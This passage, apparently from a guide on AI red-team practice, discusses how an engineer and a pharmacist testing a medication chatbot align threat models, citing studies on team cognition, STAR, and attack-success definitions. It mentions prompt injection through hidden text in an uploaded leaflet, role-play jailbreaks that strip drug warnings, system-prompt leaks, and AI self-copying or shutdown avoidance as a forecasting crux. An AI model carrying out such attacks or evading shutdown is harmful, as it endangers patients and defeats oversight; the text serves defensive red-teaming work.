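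Concept maps show more of the reasoning. The organiser gives both members the same cards, with terms such as "role-play", "tired patient", "drug database" and "overdose", and asks them to sort the cards into groups or arrange them in order of cause and effect. The engineer might link an attacker to a bypassed filter and then to a leak, while the pharmacist might link a tired patient to a misread answer and then to an overdose. The maps might also overlap, for example if both members link a bypassed filter to an overdose.

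For relatedness ratings, each member scores every pair of terms, say from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). With *n* terms there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At ten seconds per pair, ten terms (45 pairs) take seven and a half minutes, and twenty terms (190 pairs) take over half an hour.

Both methods depend on who chooses the terms. If the engineer writes the cards, "liver disease" may not be among them, and the results will show how well the pharmacist understands the engineer's problem. The organiser can avoid much of this by collecting the written statements first and taking terms from each.

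Similarity ratings can also show that people mean different things by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues used similarity ratings and judgments about features to infer how many variants of common concepts exist among people. Their method looks for clusters among many people's answers, so a red team of two or five is too small for it. Members can still rate how similar a troublesome word such as "leak" is to other terms, then discuss the pairs where their ratings differ most.

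### What the measures predict

Psychologists have used all these methods to study shared mental models, or members' common understanding of a task. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled 23 studies of 1,511 groups to examine how the similarity of members' models related to performance and to team processes such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up.

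| How researchers measured the models | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| Analysis of members' own descriptions | 0.29 (1 study) | 0.56 (2 studies) |

The figures include a correction for unreliable measurement, except for the 0.29, which comes from a single study of 20 groups.

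Questionnaires, which ask members how far they agree with statements about the task, predicted performance well but on average had almost no relationship with process. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that this is because questionnaires measure what people know but not how they organise it. The engineer and the pharmacist could both strongly agree that "the chatbot must be safe" but connect that statement to entirely different events. Ratings or maps therefore look more useful than questionnaires for an organiser who wants to know how well two people will work together.

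This is fairly weak evidence for choosing one method over another. The highest figure in the table, 0.56, comes from two studies covering 47 groups, and Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against detailed comparisons until more research is available. The questionnaire results for process varied so much between studies that an average near zero may hide strong relationships in both directions. All the figures are correlations, so working together well could have made members' models more similar.

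Red teams have a further reason for caution, because these studies measured whether members' models were similar and excluded research on whether the models were accurate. Two engineers who both forgot about patients with liver disease would score very high on similarity. The organiser shouldn't try to maximise the score, since that would remove the difference that justified inviting the pharmacist. A low score is a reason to read the members' statements and maps more closely for incompatible ideas.

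### Two rankings of the same hazards

Many teams will skip these methods and ask members to rank a list of hazards. This is quick, but it measures something else. In this invented example, the engineer and the pharmacist rank five hazards from most to least urgent:

| Hazard | Engineer | Pharmacist | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals another user's questions | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
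| Hidden text in an uploaded leaflet changes a dose | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| The chatbot gives a dose too high for liver disease | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| It omits a warning about combining two drugs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It advises a seriously ill user to wait before seeing a doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. The squared differences add up to 30, so for five hazards:

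ρ = 1 − 6 × 30 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5

With only five hazards, a correlation of −0.5 can easily arise by chance, even though it looks like serious disagreement. Of the 120 ways to order five hazards, 27 (22.5%) would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower with the engineer's ranking.

The pattern in the rankings is more informative than the coefficient. The engineer and the pharmacist agree on the order of the two security hazards and of the three clinical ones, and disagree only about which group should come first. This could reflect different values, if the engineer cares more about privacy and the pharmacist about injury, or different knowledge, if the pharmacist doesn't realise that one leak might expose thousands of users. They may also have read "urgent" differently, with one ranking by how easily someone could exploit a flaw and the other by how badly it could hurt a patient.

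A representational gap would produce the same numbers. Perhaps the pharmacist doesn't consider the leak a finding at all, and put it fourth because the form required a number. The organiser can check for this by letting members mark a hazard as "not a finding" and asking them to explain each rank in one sentence.

Relatedness ratings could also help. Five hazards make ten pairs. Suppose both members give a 6 to every pair within the security group or within the clinical group, and a 2 to every pair across the two groups. Their ratings then correlate at 1, although their rankings correlate at −0.5. They organise the hazards in the same way but have different priorities.

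Now suppose the pharmacist leaves the leak on its own and groups the hidden text with the clinical hazards, because it too ends with a patient taking the wrong dose. The rankings haven't changed, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings falls to 0.25, because the engineer is sorting hazards by how they arise and the pharmacist is sorting them by whom they hurt.

Even this doesn't prove that the engineer's and the pharmacist's representations are incompatible, since both can use a findings log with one column for the cause and another for the person harmed. Their representations would be incompatible if the engineer refused to log hazards without an attacker, or the pharmacist refused to log those without an injured patient, because then no single list could satisfy them both.

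## Facilitation methods for reaching a shared problem formulation

If the engineer won't log a hazard without an attacker, and the pharmacist won't log one without an injured patient, a facilitator has to help them write a rule that admits both kinds of hazard. The facilitator could be the organiser or anyone else with no findings in the log. It is better to schedule the session than to wait for a request. Wudaru and Prencipe point out that the usual remedies assume members know how their training shapes their view of the task, which a representational gap tends to hide.

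The evidence for the methods below comes from experiments on teams doing other tasks, a disaster exercise, case studies of three workplace teams, and studies of strangers arguing about politics. None of this work involved AI red teams, and very few of the studies measured whether a gap between participants' views narrowed.

### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training gives people a common standard for interpreting a task and judging performance on it. Employers have long used it to train managers who rate staff. The managers learn what each rating category means, study examples of good and poor performance, rate some practice cases alone, and then compare their ratings with an expert's. In the chatbot team, the facilitator would define a finding, show transcripts that do and don't qualify, and ask both testers to classify ten more. The testers would then discuss the ones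 they classified differently. This addresses their disagreement over what counts as a finding, which is one part of the gap.

*Same Page, Different Books* (Firth, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) provides the main evidence that frame-of-reference training helps with representational gaps. The study covered 249 multiteam systems, groups of specialised teams that depend on one another. The training improved the systems' performance by improving coordination between teams. This coordination improved more when teams were also well coordinated internally, though the pattern depended on what each team did.

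It is less clear whether the training narrowed any gaps. Firth and colleagues describe it as "theorized to reduce representational gaps", but the effects they report are on coordination and performance. They attribute the improvement to narrower gaps, though other explanations are possible. In *Leadership in Multiteam Systems* (DeChurch and Marks, 2006), 384 undergraduates formed 64 three-team systems and flew simulated F-22 battles. Training leaders in either strategy or coordination improved coordination between teams. Good leadership can therefore improve coordination without any exercise in defining the problem. A study could distinguish between these explanations by collecting members' concept maps or relatedness ratings before and after the training.

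The 2015 study is also about gaps between teams, so it applies more directly to a company whose security and clinical safety teams both test the chatbot than to an engineer and a pharmacist on the same team.

The method's weak point in red-teaming is the expert's answer key, because whoever writes it decides the dispute in advance. If the organiser borrows one from the security department, the pharmacist will learn to leave out the liver-disease transcript, and the training will look like a success because both testers now classify it the same way. It would be safer for each tester to contribute half the examples. When they disagree about a practice case, they should treat the disagreement as a fault in the rule and rewrite the rule.

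A common frame can also be just a shared goal, without a shared definition of the problem. Waring, Alison and colleagues (2018), in *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, observed 1,000 British emergency responders in a nine-hour exercise simulating a train derailment and bus crash. The agencies shared the goal of saving lives, but in a disaster the police may need to preserve evidence while the fire and ambulance services get people out. Earlier research had found that such a common goal is not enough to improve performance.

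Waring and colleagues concluded from observations, interviews and recordings of nine commanders' meetings that poor articulation and a limited grasp of the situation delayed information sharing. Sharing improved when agencies established what each of them could do and what information each needed. This was a single exercise without a comparison group, so it can't show that these common frames caused the improvement. Testers could easily copy the idea by each completing the sentence "Show me any transcript in which..." for the other. The engineer can help the pharmacist without learning pharmacology if he knows that the pharmacist wants to see every reply that contains a dose.

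### Perspective-taking and information elaboration

Perspective-taking means trying to understand, without judging, what another person thinks and why. It addresses the assumptions behind a member's framing, such as the pharmacist's assumption that the user is honest.

The best experiment on this is *Fostering Team Creativity* (Hoever, van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2012), in which 77 teams of three students each wrote a creative plan for improving a theatre's position. In the diverse teams, one member was responsible for artistic reputation, another for service and the local community, and the third for finances. In the uniform teams, every member had all three goals. Half the teams also read a page of instructions to take one another's perspectives, for example by asking themselves what was important to the other person. Each team had 20 minutes to agree on one plan, and coders scored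 its novelty and usefulness.

Among teams given the perspective-taking instruction, diverse teams scored 5.79 points higher than uniform ones, almost one standard deviation. Without the instruction, diverse teams scored 3.09 points lower, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The instruction included a promise that perspective-taking would make the plan more creative, which might have made people try harder, but uniform teams heard the same promise and didn't improve.

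Coders also watched videos of the discussions and rated information elaboration on a seven-point scale. The lowest score went to teams that started proposing ideas at once, and the highest to teams that discussed every perspective and tried to integrate them. In diverse teams, the perspective-taking instruction raised the score by 1.67 points, and elaboration statistically accounted for about half of the combined effect of diversity and perspective-taking on creativity. Neither disagreeing more often nor mentioning more of the facts about the theatre accounted for the effect. The evidence that elaboration explains the effect is weaker because Hoever and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction but only observed the elaboration.

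*Fostering team creativity*, an earlier conference paper by Hoever, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2010), found that reframing explained part of the effect. It defines reframing as a switch in the frame of reference from which someone approaches a problem. A facilitator can listen for these switches. For example, if the engineer asks what a tired patient would type, he is probably using the pharmacist's framing, at least for a moment.

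The theatre experiment suits the question of gaps quite well, because all the students had the same facts and different goals. But their roles came from a sheet of paper and lasted less than an hour. A student playing a finance manager has no career in finance, and should find it much easier to think like the artistic director than a pharmacist of 20 years would to think like an attacker. The study also measured the quality of one agreed plan, so it doesn't show whether members' understandings of the problem became more compatible.

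Perspective-taking fails when people imagine the wrong perspective. The engineer might assume that the pharmacist worries mainly about forged prescriptions, consider that worry carefully, and still overlook the pharmacist's actual concern. The facilitator can prevent this by asking each tester to describe the other's threat model aloud and letting the other tester correct the description.

Elaboration also takes time and sometimes achieves little. In *Information elaboration and team performance*, Resick, Murase and colleagues (2014) had 68 teams of four students run a city in the computer game SimCity 4. Members had separate roles in planning, finance, public works and social welfare. For 33 teams, disasters such as fires and tornados struck in the last four of nine rounds. In those teams, more elaboration was associated with a larger final population (a standardised coefficient of 0.55).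 In the 35 undisturbed teams, the relationship was small and not significant (0.16). In the full analysis, the amount of talking did not predict performance.

With only 35 undisturbed teams, the study could have missed a modest benefit from elaboration in a stable setting. The researchers also observed elaboration rather than assigning it, and they warn against reading the results as causal. Even so, the pattern suggests that a red team could record another variation on a known role-play attack with a line in the log and save discussion for a failure nobody had listed or a new version of the model that arrives midweek.

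Resick and colleagues also found more elaboration in teams whose members had similar views of how the city's main decisions were linked (correlation 0.26). This is again only a correlation, but it gives some reason to agree on the outline of the task before discussing individual transcripts at length.

### Shared diagrams and prototypes

The testers could also make something together instead of discussing their differences. They might draw the routes by which the chatbot could hurt someone, or mock up the first page of the findings report, and revise it whenever a new transcript doesn't fit. This addresses the cause-and-effect part of the gap, since each person has to show in a drawing what leads to what.

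*Transcending Knowledge Differences in Cross-Functional Teams* (Majchrzak, More and Faraj, 2012), a study of three quite different teams over time, contrasts two ways of dealing with differences in knowledge. A team can "traverse" the differences by identifying them, discussing them in depth and confronting them, which takes a lot of time. Or it can "transcend" them by keeping them in the background while it works on a solution.

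The three teams reached solutions without first needing to identify and confront the differences between their specialities. They quickly built rough intermediate versions, or "scaffolds", kept changing them, and avoided personal conflict. Members also took responsibility for turning what they knew into something the whole team could use.

This challenges the methods described so far, all of which ask people to examine their differences. But the study was exploratory and covered only three teams. Hislop, Bosua and Helms (2018), in *Knowledge Management in Organizations*, present it as a teaching case and ask students how typical such teams are. The teams' differences were also in knowledge, and the members may already have agreed on what problem they were solving, in which case they had no representational gap to transcend.

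Red teams also need to be careful because their members can misunderstand each other without noticing. When a team is building a solution, misunderstandings usually show up as parts that don't fit together, but the entries in a findings log don't have to fit together. The engineer and the pharmacist can get on well, fill in the same spreadsheet all week, and still produce two unrelated lists.

Diagrams can hide a disagreement too. Wudaru and Prencipe cite a 2003 study by Beth Bechky in which engineers, technicians and assemblers interpreted the same shared objects differently. If the chatbot team draws a box labelled "unsafe answer", the engineer may think of an answer that a filter should have blocked, while the pharmacist thinks of one that would be wrong for the patient. The facilitator can check for this by asking each of them to place the same transcript on the diagram and comparing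 the placements.

The sensible compromise is to start with the drawing and discuss only the differences that stop the team from finishing it. The engineer and the pharmacist could probably draw most of the routes to a dangerous dose without agreeing on what red-teaming is for. They would still need to argue about whether to include routes that don't involve an attacker.

### Understanding a colleague and trusting them

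Cronin and Weingart distinguish cognitive integration from affective integration. Cognitive integration is the ability to understand and interpret another member's perspective, and it doesn't require agreement. The engineer could understand the pharmacist's case and still suspect that it is an attempt to take over the exercise. Affective integration is the trust, respect and liking that make people receptive to views they don't yet fully understand. With this alone, the engineer would trust the pharmacist but might have no idea what the problem is with the dose.

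According to Wudaru and Prencipe, people build cognitive integration by learning unfamiliar material, exploring how it connects to what they know, and reconciling conflicting assumptions. Liking, trust, and respect develop differently. Liking grows through repeated contact and shared interests, while trust grows when people show vulnerability and come to no harm. Respect is often the hardest of the three to build.

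A one-week exercise leaves little time for any of this, so the facilitator should look for activities that serve two purposes. The pharmacist could spend half an hour watching the engineer attack the chatbot, with permission to ask naive questions, and then they could swap. Each would learn something about the other's method, see some competent work, and admit to some ignorance without being punished for it. This suggestion is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it experimentally.

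Trust can also let errors through. If the engineer accepts every clinical finding because he likes the pharmacist, the log will include the pharmacist's mistakes. He should be able to accept an entry provisionally and still ask for the source of the recommended dose.

Wudaru and Prencipe propose that the size of the gap also depends on whether people define themselves through membership of a group (collective identification) or through relationships with particular people (relational identification). They argue that collective identification widens the gap by strengthening the boundaries between professional functions and making members defensive. Relational identification should narrow it by making people more open to one another's views. They also suggest that members who identify relationally can motivate those who identify collectively.

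These propositions are untested, and they also depend on which group a person identifies with. In experiments, Astrid Homan and colleagues found that rewards creating a common identity in a diverse team helped its members elaborate on information, so loyalty to the red team might help even if loyalty to pharmacy does harm. Choosing testers by how they identify would be premature. A facilitator can still apply the idea at little risk by asking the pharmacist about a patient they remember rather than for "the pharmacy view", which invites them to defend a profession.

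### Speaking and writing

Recent experiments suggest that red-teamers should discuss their disagreements aloud rather than in the comments of the written log they usually share. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) randomly assigned 1,576 people to speak or write in 1,842 conversations with partners who disagreed with them on subjects such as the legalisation of drugs or reparations for slavery.

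In the first experiment, with 292 participants, people reported these average levels of understanding and conflict:

| Medium | Understanding | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 4.95 | 1.51 |
| Video call | 4.79 | 1.41 |
| Writing | 4.30 | 1.93 |

With voice and video combined, speaking raised understanding by 0.48 standard deviations and lowered conflict by 0.41 compared with writing. Three further experiments varied the conversations' length, interactivity and timing. Speaking improved understanding in all three, by 0.38 standard deviations overall. It reduced conflict less (0.16 overall) and less reliably. Only one experiment found a significant reduction on its own, and in another, speakers reported slightly but not significantly more conflict than writers.

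Part of the explanation is that people who spoke used more receptive language, meaning words that signal openness to an opposing view. Receptive language also predicted a good outcome more strongly in writing than in speech. A red team that has to write because its members are spread across time zones should therefore take more care over its wording.

The participants' preferences were the wrong way round. When they expected disagreement, 84% would rather write than speak.

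These figures measure felt understanding, and two testers can each feel understood while picturing different problems. Political opinions also differ from transcripts, which both testers can reread and check. Still, the experiments were randomised and the result for understanding was consistent, so this is some of the stronger evidence on how to run the discussion. The team can still keep written logs by recording the finding, discussing the objection aloud, and then recording the decision. A simple rule would be for testers to call each other once an objection in the log has received a second reply.

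### A one-page formulation for the chatbot

The following two-hour session combines the methods. It takes place on the second day, after the testers have searched alone and exchanged three transcripts.

1. Each tester reads the other's written threat model and rereads the transcripts (15 minutes).
2. The engineer describes the pharmacist's threat model aloud until the pharmacist accepts the description, and then they swap (25 minutes).
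3. Together they draw the routes by which the chatbot could hurt someone (25 minutes).
4. They draft the formulation. Each has to name something the other wants to log that their own definition would have excluded (30 minutes).
5. Working alone, they use the draft to classify six new transcripts. They compare answers and rewrite any wording that led to different ones (25 minutes).

The result might look like this:

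| Item | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| What we are testing | The public version of the chatbot, including its link to the drug database |
| Whom we want to protect | People who take medicines or give them to others, and anyone whose questions the system stores |
| Route A: ordinary use | Someone asks an honest question, perhaps badly spelled, and follows an answer that is wrong for them. This route needs no attacker and no broken safeguard. |
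| Route B: deliberate attack | Someone tries many variations, or hides text in a document, to expose data or cause a harmful answer. This route needs no patient who has already come to harm. |
| What counts as a finding | A reply or action that could lead to harm by route A, route B or both. The entry names who is at risk and gives each step from the chatbot's behaviour to the harm. |
| What doesn't count | Clumsy or unhelpful replies with no route to harm, and behaviour that requires access the public doesn't have |
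| How we log it | One entry per hazard, with separate columns for the cause, the person at risk, the seriousness of the harm, and the ease of each route |
| Anything else | Hazards that fit neither route go in a separate list, with a sentence on why they might matter. Nobody deletes them. |
| Objections | The author keeps the entry, and the other tester writes the objection next to it |

One of the three transcripts from the start of the exercise included a painkiller dose that was too high for someone with liver disease. That dose now counts as a finding by route A, and the engineer can no longer exclude it on the grounds that no safeguard failed.

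The engineer now has to write down how the leaked hidden instructions could hurt someone. If they reveal which words trigger the overdose warning, an attacker could avoid those words, and the entry stays. If they only tell the chatbot to be polite, he can't show a route to harm, and the transcript goes in the separate list. The pharmacist has accepted that an attack can matter before anyone is injured, and the engineer has agreed not to log every leaked instruction as a finding.

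The testers, who had disagreed about the severity of the third transcript, the role-play that removed a warning about mixing two drugs, can now agree that the harm would be serious, that an attacker could easily cause it, and that an honest patient would almost never cause it. Whether the developer should fix this failure before the liver-disease error is a separate decision, and two people who use this page faithfully can still disagree about it after a long discussion.

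The session takes four hours of testing time, two from each person, or 5% of a week in which both work 40 hours. In the earlier invented example, the pair kept only 35 of its 64 hazards because it discarded half of its separate findings. Assuming 5% less time means 5% fewer findings, the pair would still keep 35 hazards if the session lowered the share discarded from 50% to about 47%. Any larger reduction would make the session worth holding, provided it doesn't otherwise affect the search.

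### When a common frame removes useful differences

That condition is easy to break. According to research that Waring and colleagues cite, common frames of reference can reduce "idiosyncratic perceptions" and make judgments more consistent. That helps when people rate staff or respond to a train crash. But a red team may include someone because of an idiosyncratic perception, such as the pharmacist's way of reading a dose.

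In experiments by Bevis and colleagues, talking improved understanding and also brought people's attitudes closer together, and the researchers count both as benefits. A red team would want the better understanding, but should be wary of attitudes converging before both members have finished searching for hazards.

The rows below apply the same invented example, in which each tester finds 60% of the hazards in their own field and 10% in the other's, to four possible outcomes of a session. They show how much the outcome might matter, ignoring the time the session takes.

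| Outcome of the session | Hazards found | Hazards kept |
|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing, and the pair discards half of its separate findings | 64 | 35 |
| The pair accepts more findings and discards only a tenth of the separate ones | 64 | 58.2 |
| The testers become alike, each finding 35% of both kinds, and discard nothing | 57.75 | 57.75 |
| The pharmacist looks mainly for attacks, finding 25% of the security hazards and 10% of the clinical ones, and the pair discards nothing | 44.5 | 44.5 |

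A pair that blends the two approaches evenly loses only about six hazards in this example and keeps almost as many as in the second row. The loss is serious when one tester adopts the other's framing without the skills that go with it. An organiser might not notice, because the pair in the last row never argues. That pair also keeps more hazards than the one that discarded half its separate findings, so it would look like an improvement on the old arrangement.

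Some evidence suggests that common ground needn't narrow a team's thinking. Resick and colleagues concluded that similar mental models helped the teams they studied exchange information and did not make them rigid. But the average similarity was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little variation between teams. Members' mental models still differed considerably, so we can't infer from this result what happens when people agree about nearly everything.

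Cronin and Weingart recommend building relationships while keeping "appropriate levels of cognitive distinctiveness", but this doesn't specify what level is appropriate. *To Share or Not to Share*, a study of grant-funded teams led by researchers from different disciplines, offers a partial answer. These researchers especially wanted members to have similar knowledge of the team's vision and of how to work together. They wanted less similarity in knowledge of the research content, such as theory, methodological details, and analysis. These are preferences, and people may prefer whatever makes collaboration pleasant. But the division is reasonable for a red team, because members need the same rule for accepting a finding, and they can each keep their own idea of where to look.

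The one-page formulation follows this division by listing two routes and giving no instructions on how to search. To help protect the division, the organiser should keep the original threat models unedited, so anyone can check whether something has been lost, and each tester should return to working separately after the session, with at least one afternoon reserved for hazards the page doesn't mention.

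If the separate list stays empty for the rest of the week, the page may have covered everything, or the testers may have stopped noticing what it left out. To check, the facilitator can ask a caseworker or a patient who has never seen the page to spend an hour with the chatbot, then see whether their findings fit either route.

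## Deciding which disagreements to settle and which to record

The one-page formulation won't settle every transcript. Suppose that on Thursday the engineer and the pharmacist separately classify the same 40 transcripts as findings or non-findings, and disagree about 16. They should first find out why they disagree about each one, because a clearer rule or a reference book will settle some disagreements but not others. If they instead argue until one of them gives in, or drop every transcript they don't both call a finding, the developer will get a clean list that may be missing real hazards.

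The evidence on how to do this comes from a large human red-teaming exercise, a comparison of software that judges attacks, and a two-month debate about AI risk. The red-teaming exercise is closest to the chatbot team's situation.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What resolves it | Whether to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unclear rule | A reply gives a dangerous dose inside a short story, and the page doesn't mention fiction | Rewriting the rule and classifying the transcripts again | Record the new rule |
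| A missing fact | The engineer doesn't know whether a dose is too high for a child | Looking it up, repeating the test or asking a specialist | Only if nobody can find out in time |
| Different values | Both expect a stern warning to protect some patients and scare others off medicine they need, but they weigh the two harms differently | A decision by someone with authority | Yes |
| Different threat models | One pictures an honest carer asking the question, the other an abuser | Evidence about who asks, or a decision if there is none | Yes |

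The team should check the rule first. As long as it is ambiguous, nobody can tell whether the engineer voted "no" because he sees no danger or because he thought fiction didn't count.

Threat models are partly a matter of fact, since a developer could in principle find out how many people who ask a question mean harm. But a chatbot that hasn't launched has no users to study, so someone has to choose a threat model without that evidence, and the report should make this clear.

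Forcing consensus is most dangerous when only one team member has the knowledge or experience to recognise a hazard. If three engineers and a pharmacist vote on the liver-disease dose, the result depends mostly on how many engineers the organiser invited.

### Matched raters and a third opinion

Researchers at Google built disagreement into an early red-teaming method. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 exercise with 313 participants, all living in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked an unnamed chatbot and 286 judged the results, so about 200 must have done both. The exercise produced 8,360 dialogues, averaging 16 turns each.

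Software wrote each attacker's instructions by filling in a template with random values for up to five settings. These were the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, what kind of use to imitate (such as looking up information), a topic of the attacker's choice, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for a few, such as Asian men, for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. The random combinations also let the researchers look for weaknesses that appear only when two settings are combined. Race and gender together predicted failures better than the two did separately, and the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women.

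Weidinger and colleagues then grouped the dialogues by theme and compared them with two earlier exercises that had used more open instructions. The STAR dialogues were no more tightly clustered, which the researchers take as evidence that open instructions don't give broader coverage. This evidence is weak because the earlier exercises used different models and different people. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged (30%), but only 52 of the 3,976 STAR dialogues in the sample (1.3%). Structured instructions can spread attackers evenly over the hazards an organiser has listed, but they don't ensure that the list is complete.

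Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. Medical professionals rated the medical dialogues and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. If an attack targeted a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group. To test whether this matching mattered, the researchers also asked people outside the group to rate some of the dialogues. These are the shares of dialogues that each kind of rater considered definitely or probably in breach:

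| Rule | Raters in the targeted group | Raters outside it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

For both rules combined, in-group raters found a breach in 45% of cases. The paper gives the out-group figure as 30% in the main text but 38% or 39% in the tables. Even the higher figures are puzzling, because a combined rate shouldn't be lower than both of the separate rates. The difference for hate speech is the more reliable result, although only 17% of the dialogues had raters of both kinds, so the two groups mostly judged different dialogues.

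In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while out-group raters seemed readier to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. The out-group raters therefore weren't simply less sensitive, and a team that kept only the breaches both groups recognised could lose some of each kind.

Belonging to the targeted group made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. In-group attackers broke the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and out-group attackers in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that lived experience may matter more for recognising a harmful reply than for provoking one. The Korean study of university stereotypes had no outsiders for comparison.

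When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person, matched in the same way, read the dialogue and both explanations and gave another rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. These arbitrators usually agreed with part of each explanation. The written reasons also showed that some rules were ambiguous. Raters disagreed about whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, whether the chatbot is to blame when an attacker tricks it, and whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity.

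The effect of arbitration is much less clear, because Weidinger and colleagues don't report how many dialogues went to an arbitrator or how many verdicts changed as a result. Their evidence that arbitrators reasoned carefully comes from reading a sample of explanations. That evidence is a good reason to ask raters to explain their ratings, but a weaker reason to treat the third rating as correct.

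The trigger for arbitration also misses some disagreements over whether a rule was broken. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart on the scale, so that pair doesn't go to an arbitrator. Averaging the ratings would be worse, because on a scale of 1 to 4, two hesitant raters who choose 2 and 3 have the same average, 2.5, as two certain raters who choose 1 and 4. A red team that copies the method should send every disagreement over whether something is a finding to a third reader.

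Raters still disagreed a lot despite careful instructions and matching. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.50. Judging also took about as long as attacking, accounting for 1,622 of the 3,236 hours of work.

### How the definition of success changes the result

Many red teams don't write their own rule for what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the software that judged the responses.

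To see how much this matters, they gave identical responses to eight automated evaluators from those papers. The responses came from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, which the researchers attacked in two ways with 520 harmful requests. For the weaker attack, one researcher also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. These are the success rates for that attack according to the researcher and two of the evaluators:

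| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A team using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama-3 was the safer model, while a team using OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. Only the difference measured with OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

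The two evaluators disagreed with the human labels for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the researcher counted as successes, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier requires an unambiguous example of what the attacker requested, so some of these misses probably reflect a stricter criterion. OpenAI Moderation counted 34 Llama-3 responses that the researcher didn't, but 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. It scored each response without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A red team might reasonably report results under both a strict and a lenient definition of misinformation, but it has no reason to keep counting refusals as successful attacks.

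The most useful result for a mixed team is that most of the successes were among the disputed responses. The eight evaluators unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, unanimously accepted 10, and split on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher considered successes, so a team that kept only what all eight accepted would have kept at most nine of the 48. But a team that kept everything any evaluator accepted would have kept 122 responses, at least 74 of which were not successes by the human labels.

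These evaluators are programs, and two people might disagree about different responses than the programs did. The human labels also come from one person, who had trouble checking claims about unfamiliar countries. Still, the result is a strong reason not to require unanimity when harmful responses are rare and many of them are borderline.

A rule can also clearly define what is harmful without setting a cutoff. One evaluator scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

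Wan and colleagues trace much of the variation to how evaluators combine two questions: whether the model did what the attacker asked, and whether the output could cause harm. Human labelers counted weapons or hacking instructions that looked usable, even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do damage. The chatbot team could also set different rules for different hazards. It might log any reply that agrees to help someone poison a relative, even if the method is nonsense, but log a wrong dose only if following it could hurt someone.

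Some conclusions didn't depend on the definition. All eight evaluators found that the stronger attack succeeded more often than the weaker one, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A team doesn't need to spend long on a disputed definition if every reasonable version of it leads to the same conclusion.

### Whether long discussion makes threat models converge

An organiser might hope that the engineer and the pharmacist would agree if they had more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding test of a similar hope, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

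Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in predicting events, and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated on a forum, and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The participants and organisers also suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change people's minds.

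| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the modest fall among the concerned participants can't all be due to the discussion. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

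Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. That assessment may be a little generous, since a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group had begun its own summary with that claim.

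Short-term predictions explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

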